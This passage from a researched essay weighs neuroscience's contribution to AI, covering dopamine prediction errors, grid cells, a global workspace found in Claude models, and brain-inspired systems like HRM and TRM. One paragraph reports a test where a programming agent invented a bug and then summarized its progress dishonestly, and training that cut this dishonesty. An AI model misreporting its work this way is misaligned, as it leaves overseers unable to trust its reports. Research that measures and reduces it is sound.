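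But dopamine doesn't follow the simple equation everywhere. In some regions it rises steadily as a fully predictable reward approaches, when δ should be zero. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) keeps the error signal and accounts for the rise by letting learned values fade with time, so that even a familiar reward still produces an error.

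### A prediction from AI about mice

A single number is a poor forecast when rewards vary. If a mouse gets nothing or ten drops of juice equally often, the average is five, which it never gets. In 2017 Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a way for a program to learn the whole range of likely rewards. They developed it to improve scores on Atari games, and the scores improved.

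One version of this method, called distributional reinforcement learning, uses many learners that respond differently to good and bad news. Let α⁺ be the fraction by which a learner raises its estimate after a pleasant surprise, and α⁻ the fraction by which it lowers it after a disappointment. If nothing and ten drops are equally likely, the estimate stops drifting when

α⁺ · (10 − V) = α⁻ · V, so V = 10 · α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

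A balanced learner settles at 5. An optimistic learner, which weights better-than-expected rewards three times as heavily as worse-than-expected ones, settles at 7.5, and a pessimistic learner with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. A reward of six drops gives the optimistic learner an error of −1.5 and the pessimistic one an error of +3.5. Together, the learners' estimates capture how rewards are spread out, which the average alone does not show.

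In 2020 Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard looked for this pattern in recordings from the dopamine neurons of mice given rewards of seven different sizes. Different neurons switched from a dip in firing to a burst at different reward sizes. If every neuron carried the same error, they would all have switched at about the same size. Neurons that switched at larger rewards also responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as the theory requires, and the team could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards from the neurons' activity.

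*Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* extends the finding to single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in weighing choices. Neurons there differed in the values they predicted and in how quickly they learned from good and bad surprises. Researchers looked for this variation only after engineers had used the idea in AI for video games.

Experience replay has a more complicated history. In 1992 Long-Ji Lin had his programs store past steps and train on them repeatedly, because a robot's experience is slow and expensive to collect. Two years later Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton reported that cells in a rat's hippocampus that had been active together while the rat explored tended to be active together again during sleep. Related theories predate both results. Marr suggested in the early 1970s that the hippocampus holds memories for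 a while and later passes them to the neocortex.

Replay became famous in 2015, when DeepMind's DQN program learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen image. DQN trained on randomly chosen memories because successive frames of a game are too alike to learn from in order. Its designers called replay biologically inspired, and *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis et al., 2017) connects it with theories about the brain's memory systems. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had done his doctorate on memory and the hippocampus. Brain research may well have encouraged the team to use replay, but Lin had already provided the method and an engineering reason for it.

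### Methods without a settled counterpart

Backpropagation came from calculus. Engineers in control theory used closely related methods around 1960 to plan the paths of rockets. Seppo Linnainmaa published the general procedure in Finland in 1970 without mentioning brains, and Paul Werbos proposed applying it to neural networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986. The rule assigns each unit j a share of the blame for the network's mistake:

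δⱼ = f′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wⱼₖ · δₖ

Here zⱼ is the unit's total input, f′ is how sharply its output responds to a small change in that input, δₖ is the blame that the program has already assigned to each unit k in the next layer, and wⱼₖ is the strength of the forward connection from j to k. The last term is hard to explain in a brain, which would have to send signals backwards using those same strengths to work out the blame at j. Kurzweil had doubted that brains have the necessary backward connections, and nobody has found a set whose strengths exactly match the forward ones.

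The brain may achieve something similar to backpropagation by other means. Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, call backpropagation biologically implausible but note that predictive coding makes almost the same changes to the weights under certain assumptions. Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues found in 2016 that small networks can learn even when the error signals travel back through fixed random weights. These results show that a brain could do something like backpropagation. Engineers adopted the method without knowing whether the brain does, which is still an open question.

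Attention in transformers, the networks behind large language models, is another method whose name promises more neuroscience than it contains. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in 2014 for machine translation. Earlier programs had squeezed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. The new program could go back to any word of the original as it wrote each word of the translation. Google researchers built the transformer around a version of this in 2017:

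attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

For every word, the model computes a query Q, a key K and a value V, each a list of numbers. It compares a word's query with the keys of the other words to get a score for each. It divides the scores by √d, where d is the length of the lists, to keep them moderate, then turns them into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model then mixes the values in those proportions.

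Rao and colleagues write that this mechanism was inspired by human attention. That is at most a small influence from psychology. A person attends to a few things and neglects others because the capacity to process them is limited, whereas a transformer compares every pair of words at full precision and can do so dozens of times in each layer. Bahdanau later wrote, in an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published, that the idea came from translation exercises in his school English lessons, when his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. He was drawing on his own experience of reading, which required no knowledge of neuroscience.

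### Do networks grow grid cells?

In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser's laboratory in Norway discovered grid cells in rats. Each of these neurons fires when the rat is at any of many places in a room, which form a regular pattern of triangles. Most researchers think that grid cells help an animal keep track of where it is by adding up its own movements, a process called path integration.

Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, reported in 2018 that an artificial network could develop grid cells by itself. They gave it the speed and turning of a simulated rat and trained it to predict the activity of place cells, which mark single locations, and head-direction cells. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to fire in grid-like patterns. When the team connected the network to a program that searched mazes for a goal, the program took shortcuts it had not seen before. This looked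 like strong support for the ideas that the brain uses grids because they are the best solution and that engineers benefit from copying the brain.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in a 2022 case study of the entorhinal-hippocampal circuit, which contains grid cells and place cells. They trained thousands of networks with different settings. Nearly all learned to track position, but few developed grid cells. Grid cells appeared mainly when the researchers gave the simulated place cells an excitatory center surrounded by a ring of inhibition, and the grid's spacing depended on the width they chose for this profile. Nobody has shown that real place cells have this profile. On this view, the designers had unintentionally chosen training targets that produce grid cells.

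Li, Deng and Wang had already found signs of this sensitivity in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020). Their networks, which navigated by sight, developed grid-like units only with suitable training settings. They also found grid-like behaviour in networks whose tasks had nothing to do with space, which they took as evidence that grids are an effective code in general. It could equally mean that many networks form grids easily, in which case finding a grid in a network is weak evidence about the purpose grids serve in a rat.

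Ben Sorscher and colleagues, whose networks Schaeffer's team had also criticized, replied that their mathematical theory had predicted which settings would produce grids. This answers the charge that the results were accidental, but the failed networks still disprove the simpler claim that any network that learns path integration will develop grid cells. Theorists now tend to state the extra requirements openly. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022) derives grid cells from a short list of constraints, and *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) produces them by adding a particular kind of normalization.

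### How large is the debt?

Hassabis and colleagues argued in 2017 that neuroscience had contributed a great deal to AI and that researchers should expect more from it. They called the human brain "the only existing proof" that intelligence of this kind is possible. They thought neuroscience could suggest new algorithms and reassure engineers that an existing one was worth pursuing. Zador and colleagues went further in 2023, calling neuroscience an essential driver of progress in AI and asking for more investment in research that joins the two fields.

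Gershman reads the same history and finds that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain, while ideas flowed mostly the other way. His reason, which recalls the video game chip experiment, is that researchers have to know what sort of structure to look for. That knowledge has usually come from other fields. Neuroscientists got their theory of efficient coding from Claude Shannon's work on telephone lines, their account of how vision breaks up an image from Fourier's mathematics, and their best-known models of memory from the physics of magnets. Temporal-difference learning fits this pattern well, since researchers used its equation to make sense of seven years of dopamine recordings.

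Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe this exchange of ideas more enthusiastically. They write that many neuroscientists now hope deep networks will provide theories of how brains perceive, think and act.

The disagreement is partly over what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology as well as the study of neurons, so Rescorla and Wagner's rule counts as a contribution. Gershman asks more narrowly whether engineers learned what to build from a biological finding. His question is better for judging the neuroscience route, because that route depends on understanding the brain's mechanisms, while Goertzel had been using psychology without waiting for those mechanisms to be understood.

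Gershman's test may still miss the brain's influence on which ideas researchers kept pursuing. For long periods most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end. Those who kept working on them, including Hinton, did so partly because they knew that a brain is a network of simple units that learns. This gave them reason to believe that some algorithm would work, even though they didn't know which one. Without that belief, the field might have taken longer to try large networks. Nobody can measure this sort of influence from the papers alone.

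The papers do show that the useful borrowings were simple and old. The artificial neuron dates from 1943, and the layout of convolutional networks comes from recordings made around 1960. Neuroscience has grown enormously since then, but engineers can point to less that AI has gained from it. Gershman suggests a more modest use for neuroscience. If engineers invent a method and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, that is some evidence the engineers are on a good track, at least if they want human-like intelligence. Distributional reinforcement learning is a good example.

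Neuroscience and AI separately arrived at nearly the same idea about prediction, which AI researchers use to train language models. Rao and colleagues describe next-word prediction as a form of predictive coding, but say that AI researchers found it independently. Shannon had asked people to guess the next letter of an English text by 1951, and speech engineers were using word prediction by the 1970s. Rao and colleagues want engineers to borrow more deliberately from neuroscience, by giving models separate networks for actions, a layered structure of reusable parts, and a memory for events. They argue for these additions by pointing to what current models lack. The success of next-word prediction can't support their argument, because the method didn't come from predictive coding.

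### A workspace that nobody designed

In 1988 the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialized processors that work separately and share a little of their information through a "global workspace". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader whose brain adjusts posture and breathing without the reader noticing, but who can describe, control and reason with a plan about where to go shopping. According to Baars's theory, only the plan has entered the workspace.

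Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's own Claude models. A transformer passes each word through many layers, and every layer updates a long list of numbers h. The researchers measured how a small change to h at one layer would affect the final list, from which the model chooses this word and later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

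J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

They could use J to compute, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the direction of change in h that makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point. They call the space of these directions the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in a layer's numbers.

The J-space matters for much more than choosing words. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space in successive layers, though neither was in the text. In another test, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. The model then named the language as French and gave the old currency as the franc, but it kept writing fluent Spanish, so the swap changed its deliberate answers without affecting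 its routine prediction.

To compare the J-space with the rest of the model's activity, the team also split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, usually 6 or 7 per cent of the variation, and the part outside. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the outside part at the same strength. The team also ablated, or removed, the most active J-space directions. The model could still judge the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on problems with a hidden intermediate step fell close to zero under the heaviest ablation. It did much better on arithmetic when it could write down its steps.

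No engineer built a workspace into Claude. It formed during the training on text, before the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to flexible thinking, on which brains and machines both converge. They have an interest in the result, because they and Jean-Pierre Changeux turned Baars's idea into a theory about neurons, but they also list serious differences. The brain keeps a thought going with signals that loop back through the cortex, while a transformer passes each word through its layers once. The J-space held about 25 active words at a time, compared with three or four items in human working memory, although many of those words seemed to be aspects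 of the same idea.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that the paper shows some of the model's representations are available for reasoning and report in a way that others are not. They are less sure that these representations form one connected system, and they note that the full theory also requires separate modules, a bottleneck between them, and a broadcast to all of them. The method selects directions that have a wide influence on later words, so the finding that their influence is wide is partly a result of the selection.

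Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company, so they are unlikely to be specific to Claude. His commentary also explains them without reference to the brain. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the intermediate answers somewhere. If many of its circuits use those answers, storing them in one common format is efficient, just as programmers agree on how the parts of a program will exchange data. Nanda had suspected for this reason alone that such a shared space existed.

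If brain-like organization appears without anyone designing it, that organization is probably a good one, and perhaps less specific to biology than it seemed. This mildly supports the idea that general intelligence rests on a few compact principles, but it weakens the case for the neuroscience route, because engineers got the workspace from training and did not need Baars or Dehaene to specify it. The resemblance isn't fully independent evidence, though, because some of it may come from Claude's training text, in which people wrote down the contents of their own workspaces.

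Neuroscience did help afterwards. Dehaene and Naccache point out that their theory helped Anthropic's researchers know what to look for, and the findings then led to a new way of training. If a model reasons through words it might later produce, teaching it what to write when it is interrupted and asked to reflect should also change what it does when it isn't interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tried this on Claude Haiku 4.5, using reflections based on ethical principles. They tested it on cases where a programming agent had invented a bug and then had to summarize its progress. The average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When they removed the J-space directions for words about ethics and reflection, the score rose back to 0.22.

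## What happened to systems built on theories of the brain?

Convolution, prediction errors and replay are single ideas that engineers fitted into systems they had designed for other reasons. A few people have built a whole system on a theory of how the brain works. Their results test the neuroscience route more directly, as long as someone checks which part of the system produced them. A program that imitates the brain can succeed for another reason, such as how it was trained. To check, researchers have to remove the brain-derived part, or replace it with a conventional one, and see how far the score falls.

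### Kurzweil's pattern recognizers

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil arranged his 300 million cortical modules in a hierarchy. Each module is a pattern recognizer of about 100 neurons. It has a list of the simpler patterns that make up its own, each weighted by importance, and it fires when enough of them are present. He held that people learn mainly by forming connections between recognizers.

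When someone reads the printed word APPLE, the lowest-level recognizers respond to single strokes. Two slanting lines and a crossbar together set off a recognizer for A, and other strokes set off recognizers for P and L. These letter recognizers send signals to a recognizer for the whole word. Once the word recognizer has received A, P, P and L, it sends a signal down to the recognizers for E, which then need less evidence to fire. When the word is complete, its recognizer sends signals to recognizers for phrases, and it can also activate the same idea of an apple that seeing or tasting the fruit would.

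The signal from above can settle a doubtful case. Suppose a smudge makes the last letter of APPLE look more like F than E, by odds of 3 to 2. If E follows A-P-P-L 600 times as often as F does, the combined odds are 600 × 2/3, or 400 to 1 in favour of E.

Kurzweil compared this scheme to a hierarchical hidden Markov model, a statistical method that his engineers had used for recognizing speech. An ordinary hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of states s that nobody observes directly, such as the parts of a vowel, each of which produces a sound o:

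P(states, sounds) = P(s₁) · P(o₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁) · P(o₂|s₂) · …

The program looks for the chain of states that makes the recorded sounds most probable. In the hierarchical version, a state can itself be a smaller Markov model, so a model of a sentence contains models of words, which contain models of sounds. This method came from statistics and engineering, so its success in speech recognition was not evidence that anyone had learned it from the cortex. Its position in that field was also weakening. In the year Kurzweil's book came out, researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM jointly reported that deep neural networks identified speech sounds better than the statistical mixtures engineers had been using with hidden Markov models.

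Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reviewed the book for *The New Yorker* in November 2012. He pointed out that others, including Jeff Hawkins, had already proposed similar hierarchies, and complained that Kurzweil offered little evidence from psychology and no working program to show that the theory could account for a mind. The lack of evidence matters more here than the lack of originality, because a theory that explains how people read a smudged word may not explain how they plan a journey or follow an argument.

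Kurzweil soon had an opportunity to build such a program when he joined Google as a director of engineering in December 2012 to work on language. In 2017 his group produced a more efficient version of Smart Reply, Gmail's feature for suggesting short answers to emails. The program turned a message and each possible reply into lists of numbers, x and y, and ranked the replies by the product x · y. Kurzweil and his colleague Brian Strope described the design as a hierarchy of modules inspired by how people understand language. But the program used feedforward networks, in which signals do not pass back down, and the engineers trained them with backpropagation on a very large number of real exchanges. In 2018 the group released the Universal Sentence Encoder, one version of which was a transformer, and Talk to Books, which searched more than 100,000 books for sentences that might answer a question.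 These products were useful, but they used the same methods as the rest of the industry and did not test the pattern recognition theory of mind.

### Hawkins: from sequences to a thousand brains

Jeff Hawkins, who made his name with the PalmPilot pocket computer in the 1990s, argued in *On Intelligence* (2004) that the cortex is a memory that constantly predicts what will come next. In 2005 he co-founded the company Numenta to build software on that principle. He called the theory hierarchical temporal memory.

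Numenta's program arranges its cells in columns, typically 2,048 columns of 32 cells, and each input activates about 40 of the columns. All the cells in a column respond to the same input, but earlier inputs determine which of them fire. For example, if the program has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y, one set of cells in the B columns is ready to fire after A, and a different set is ready after X. Each set of B cells leads to a different set of C cells, so the program can predict D after A-B-C and Y after X-B-C. If no cell in an activated column is ready, all of them fire, which indicates that the input was unexpected. The program strengthens connections that led to correct predictions and weakens those that did not, so it can keep learning while it runs.

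In 2016 Yuwei Cui, Subutai Ahmad and Hawkins compared this program with conventional ones, including a recurrent network trained with backpropagation, on forecasting the demand for taxis in New York. It was about as accurate as the best of them and adjusted faster when the researchers altered the pattern of demand. On a benchmark Numenta had designed for spotting unusual events in streams of data, the company reported a score of 70.1 out of 100 for its own program in 2017 and 69.9 for the runner-up. These are respectable results on modest problems, but they did not lead to a more general intelligence. From about 2019 much of Numenta's work went into keeping most units in ordinary deep networks inactive so that the networks needed less computation, and in 2023 it was selling software for running language models on standard processors.

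Hawkins meanwhile revised the theory into the Thousand Brains theory, in which each cortical column learns complete models of objects by itself, instead of passing fragments up a long hierarchy. A column records what it senses at each place on an object, using coordinates fixed to the object. Many columns sense the same object through different patches of skin or retina, and they vote on what it is. Hawkins suspects that people use similar coordinates for abstract ideas, including mathematics.

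Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, put the first program built on this theory through its first quantitative tests. They named it Monty, after Vernon Mountcastle. A sensor looks at a small patch of an object through a depth camera and reports where the patch is and which way its surface faces. A learning module, which stands for a cortical column, keeps a list of hypotheses, each consisting of an object, its orientation R and a location x on it. When the sensor moves by v, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

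x(new) = x(old) + R⁻¹ · v

The module then compares the sensor's reading with what it has stored near that location. If the object is a mug lying on its side, moving the sensor left should reach the handle, and finding it there adds evidence for that hypothesis. A surface facing the wrong way counts against a hypothesis, but the wrong colour does not, because shape matters more than colour in identifying an object. The module stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the others.

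Leadholm and colleagues showed Monty a standard collection of household objects from 14 angles each. They report that it could recognize the objects in new orientations, detect symmetry, and learn continually without the forgetting common in deep networks. Recognition was faster when Monty's modules voted and when it used its own models to guide its movements.

However, the setting was easy in some respects. During training, the researchers told Monty which object it was examining and how the object was turned. Monty also stores each object as a separate set of points, so learning one object has little opportunity to overwrite another. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that the method resembles particle filters, which robots use to work out where they are by keeping and scoring many guesses. Roboticists had already treated object recognition as this kind of problem by 2011, without a theory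 of cortical columns. Monty shows that the Thousand Brains theory is definite enough to program. But the part of the theory that bears on AGI is its claim that columns handle language and mathematics in the same way as objects, and Monty has so far dealt only with objects. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), an earlier account of the plan, describes Monty as a simple, first-generation implementation.

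### Spaun and the recursive cortical network

Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada published Spaun in November 2012. It simulated 2.5 million neurons that fire in pulses. It took a small camera image as input and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could do eight tasks, including copying digits, remembering lists, counting, gambling for rewards and completing patterns like those in an IQ test. A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help select actions, switched Spaun from one step to the next.

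Spaun represents a digit or a position in a list as a long list of numbers, which a group of neurons carries in its firing rates. To remember "4, then 3", it binds each digit to its position with an operation called circular convolution, written ⊛, and adds the results:

memory = first ⊛ four + second ⊛ three

Combining the memory with the inverse of "second" gives back approximately "three". Because errors build up as the list grows, Spaun recalls the beginning and end of a list more accurately than the middle, as people do. It correctly recognized 94 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with about 98 per cent for people, and did about as well as people on a simple version of the pattern test. A conventional network from the same year recognized 99.77 per cent of the digits.

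Spaun was impressive as a model of how one brain can do many things. It is less informative about whether neuroscience can lead to AGI, because its designers worked out the steps of nearly every task themselves and then calculated the connections that would carry them out. Its binding operation also came from mathematical psychology, where Tony Plate had developed it in the 1990s. Each simulated second took about two and a half hours of computing.

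Eliasmith's group did produce something other engineers used. In 2019 it published the Legendre Memory Unit, a compact way to hold a sliding window of the recent past, which grew out of its work on how networks of neurons could represent time. In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues showed that the unit was a special case of a more general mathematical method. That method led to state-space models, a family of networks that some developers now use in place of transformers or together with them. The idea spread as mathematics that engineers could use without simulating neurons.

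Vicarious, a company that Dileep George co-founded after leaving Numenta, came closer to beating deep learning. Its recursive cortical network, published in 2017, could read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites once used to block automated programs. The network processed a shape's outline separately from its surface, a design based on findings about the visual cortex. Sideways connections kept neighbouring pieces of an outline aligned, and feedback from higher levels was used to determine which of two overlapping letters an edge belonged to. The network solved 66.6 per cent of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA is useless if a program can solve even 1 per cent of its puzzles.

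In 2014 a Google team reported that a convolutional network could read the hardest reCAPTCHAs 99.8 per cent of the time, but the network had been trained on millions of labelled images. The recursive cortical network needed only a few examples of each letter and was far less brittle. When the Vicarious team spaced the letters 25 per cent further apart, a convolutional network's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 7 per cent, while the recursive network's did not fall.

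This is the best result of any system here for learning from few examples. But the team had built much of what defines a letter's shape into the network, which helps with outlines and may not help with anything else. Comparing it with a convolutional network that had none of this knowledge can't show whether the assumptions had to come from the cortex or whether any sensible assumptions about outlines would have worked. Vicarious later sold software for warehouse robots, and a robotics company owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, bought it in 2022.

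### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Unlike these systems, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) had a thorough test of whether its brain-derived part was responsible for its results. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), most of them at Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, introduced it in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* as a small network inspired by the brain. They wanted a network that could reason at length internally, without writing out its steps in words as language models do.

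They started from evidence that higher areas of the cortex work slowly and guide faster activity in lower ones. HRM accordingly has two modules, both built from ordinary transformer layers. The fast module updates its state z_L at every step, using the puzzle x, and the slow module updates its state z_H only after every T steps:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) after every T steps

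The program read the answer from z_H. In most experiments, each pass had two cycles, and in each cycle the fast module took two steps and the slow module took one. The program ran as many as 16 passes on the same puzzle, starting each from the states the previous one had reached. During training, it compared its answer with the correct one after every pass.

Wang and colleagues also changed how the network learns. Backpropagation through a repeated process normally requires storing every step and sending the error back through all of them, which they considered implausible in a brain. HRM sends the error back only through the last step of each module. This shortcut saves memory, and it is mathematically justified if the states have settled by that step.

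HRM's best-known result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that François Chollet devised in 2019. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. With 27 million parameters and about a thousand training examples, HRM scored 40.3 per cent on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a much larger language model, scored 34.5 per cent. HRM also solved 55 per cent of a set of very hard Sudokus and found the shortest path through 74.5 per cent of large mazes. A transformer of the same size scored 21 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and zero on the other two tests.

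To strengthen the comparison with the brain, Wang and colleagues measured how many dimensions each module's activity occupied, using the participation ratio

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where each λ is the amount of variation along one direction. If activity varies equally in ten directions, PR is 10, and if it varies in only one, PR is 1. The slow module scored 89.95 and the fast one 30.22, a ratio of about 3. In the mouse cortex, the ratio between higher and lower areas is about 2.25. An untrained HRM showed no such difference. The authors were careful to call this evidence correlational. It shows that training gave the modules different roles, but not that the difference helped HRM solve puzzles.

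### What ARC Prize found

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested HRM on private puzzles and roughly confirmed the claimed performance. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, which the foundation found impressive for its size, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, which the foundation did not consider meaningful progress.

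The foundation then replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of the same size and kept everything else. The untuned transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. HRM used more computation, which may explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues' own transformer had done far worse because it answered in a single pass.

The repeated passes mattered much more. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. The benefit came mostly during training. A model trained with 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

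Engineers had already built something similar to the outer loop without the neuroscience. ARC Prize points out that an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, had a similar loop and a similar way of deciding when to stop. Wang and colleagues do connect the outer loop with rhythms that control when the brain learns, so someone who favours the brain-inspired account could argue that this part is brain-inspired too.

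HRM was also less general than its scores suggested. To answer a puzzle, it receives the new grid and a label for the puzzle, but not the example grids. It learns what each label means from the examples during training, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. When ARC Prize trained it only on the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 others, it still scored 31 per cent, down from 41. Most of what it learned was therefore specific to particular puzzles. The labels also take about 449 million parameters, on top of the 27 million in the network, according to *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026).

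Renee Ge, Qianli Liao and Tomaso Poggio of MIT reached a similar conclusion about the two modules in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025). Poggio is interested in brains himself and had worked with Marr on depth perception. The team removed the slow module and doubled the number of layers in the fast one. The resulting model did as well as the original or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. They also noticed that HRM's supposedly brain-like learning rule is very close to how engineers train diffusion models, the networks that generate images by removing noise in stages.

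### A smaller network without the biology

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, built the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which keeps HRM's repetition but drops the biology. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) says HRM's biological arguments made it very hard to tell why the model had the parts it did. TRM uses one two-layer network in place of HRM's two four-layer networks. Like HRM, it has two states, but they have everyday meanings, with y the current answer and z the working that led to it. The network improves z several times using the puzzle and y, then uses z to improve y.

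With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, compared with HRM's 40.3 and 5.0. It solved 85.3 per cent of the mazes. On Sudoku, a version with 5 million parameters reached 87.4 per cent, and Jolicoeur-Martineau changed one thing at a time to see what mattered:

| Design | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate networks for the two states | 82.4% |
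| TRM with seven states | 77.6% |
| TRM with only one state | 71.9% |
| TRM with HRM's shortcut for sending back errors | 56.5% |

The result in the last row is the hardest to reconcile with the neuroscience route. Wang and colleagues had defended the shortcut partly because a brain could plausibly use it, but adding it to TRM removed nearly all of TRM's advantage. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that HRM's states had not settled when the method assumed they had. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) confirms this and reports that HRM often stays at the first stable answer it reaches, which can be wrong.

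*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that TRM won first place among the papers in the foundation's 2025 competition. Like HRM, TRM needs labels, so it is not a general intelligence either. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM scores zero without the right labels, and that voting over a thousand altered copies of each puzzle adds almost 11 points to its score.

### Do two speeds help after all?

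The brain-inspired account could still explain the single-state result in the table, because TRM needed two states that change at different rates. Several groups investigated this in 2026.

*Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) provides the best evidence for processing at two speeds. It compares language models of about 1.2 billion parameters that reuse the same layers many times. One repeats a single block, while the other has a fast block and a slow one, like HRM. They were scored on their error in predicting the next piece of text, so lower is better. The single-block model got stuck at about 7.6 in five runs, which is equivalent to choosing among e^7.6, or about 2,000, equally likely continuations. The two-speed model reached 4.18, equivalent to about 65.

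That is a very large difference, but the two-speed model also had gates, which limit how much each step can change the state, and these could account for much of it. The test also covered only one body of text and one model size. When Han gave an ordinary transformer and the two-speed model the same settings, the transformer did slightly better, scoring 4.70 against the two-speed model's 4.90.

Later work suggests that keeping the repeated steps stable matters a lot. In *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models*, Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues (2026) retrained HRM, TRM and a third design on six kinds of puzzle. The third design, from *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), repeatedly updates a single state. It solved 77.6 per cent of the Sudokus, compared with 50 per cent for their retrained HRM. They then built their own 13.6-million-parameter model, which limits the size of each update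 and uses a gate. It solved 98.4 per cent of the Sudokus and 59.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, compared with 18.3 and 33.5 per cent for a network without repetition.

Shakhvalieva and colleagues also tested whether the fast and slow states need separate networks. Separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, while a shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. They conclude that an explicit hierarchy isn't needed, but their own model still updates one state more often than the other, so the result counts against separate networks, not against using two speeds. Neri and colleagues tried adding a third speed and saw no consistent benefit, but they had so little computing power that all their models solved almost nothing, and they leave the question open.

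The clearest explanation so far comes from Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. They reduced TRM to a single state s with one rule:

s ← (1 − a) · s + a · f(s + x)

Each number in s has its own fixed rate a. If a is 1, the number copies the network's latest output, and if a is close to 0, the number is an average over many steps. The model reads its answer only from the half of these numbers that changes more slowly. With the same data and computation, the model beat TRM by 3.8 points on Sudoku and matched it on mazes. It also beat TRM's published score on ARC-AGI-1 by 5.4 points.

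So having a fast part and a slow part does help. Glass and colleagues think this is because slow averaging stops the network from memorizing. A version of TRM with one ordinary state solved more than 99 per cent of its training Sudokus but at most 57.4 per cent of new ones. Wang and colleagues' interpretation was that abstract planning guides detailed work, but the benefit need not have anything to do with that. Engineers had also used recurrent networks with several timescales for years before HRM. The brain may well have fast and slow processes for a similar reason, but nobody has tested that.

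### Too little money?

These theories were good enough to produce working programs, some of which beat conventional ones on particular tasks. But no group built a system that could do many kinds of intellectual work, and three of the companies or teams (Kurzweil's, Numenta and Vicarious) ended up mostly building or selling something more conventional. When other researchers examined HRM's components, they found that its two brain-inspired modules added little and that its brain-inspired learning rule hurt performance. The useful parts could be described in engineering terms as repeatedly improving the same answer, keeping the state from changing too abruptly, and averaging over time.

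HRM is only one case, and critics could easily test it because its code was public and took little compute to run. Its design was also based only very loosely on the brain. Two transformers running at different speeds are very different from a cortical circuit, so HRM's failure to benefit from them is weak evidence against a theory as specific as Hawkins's.

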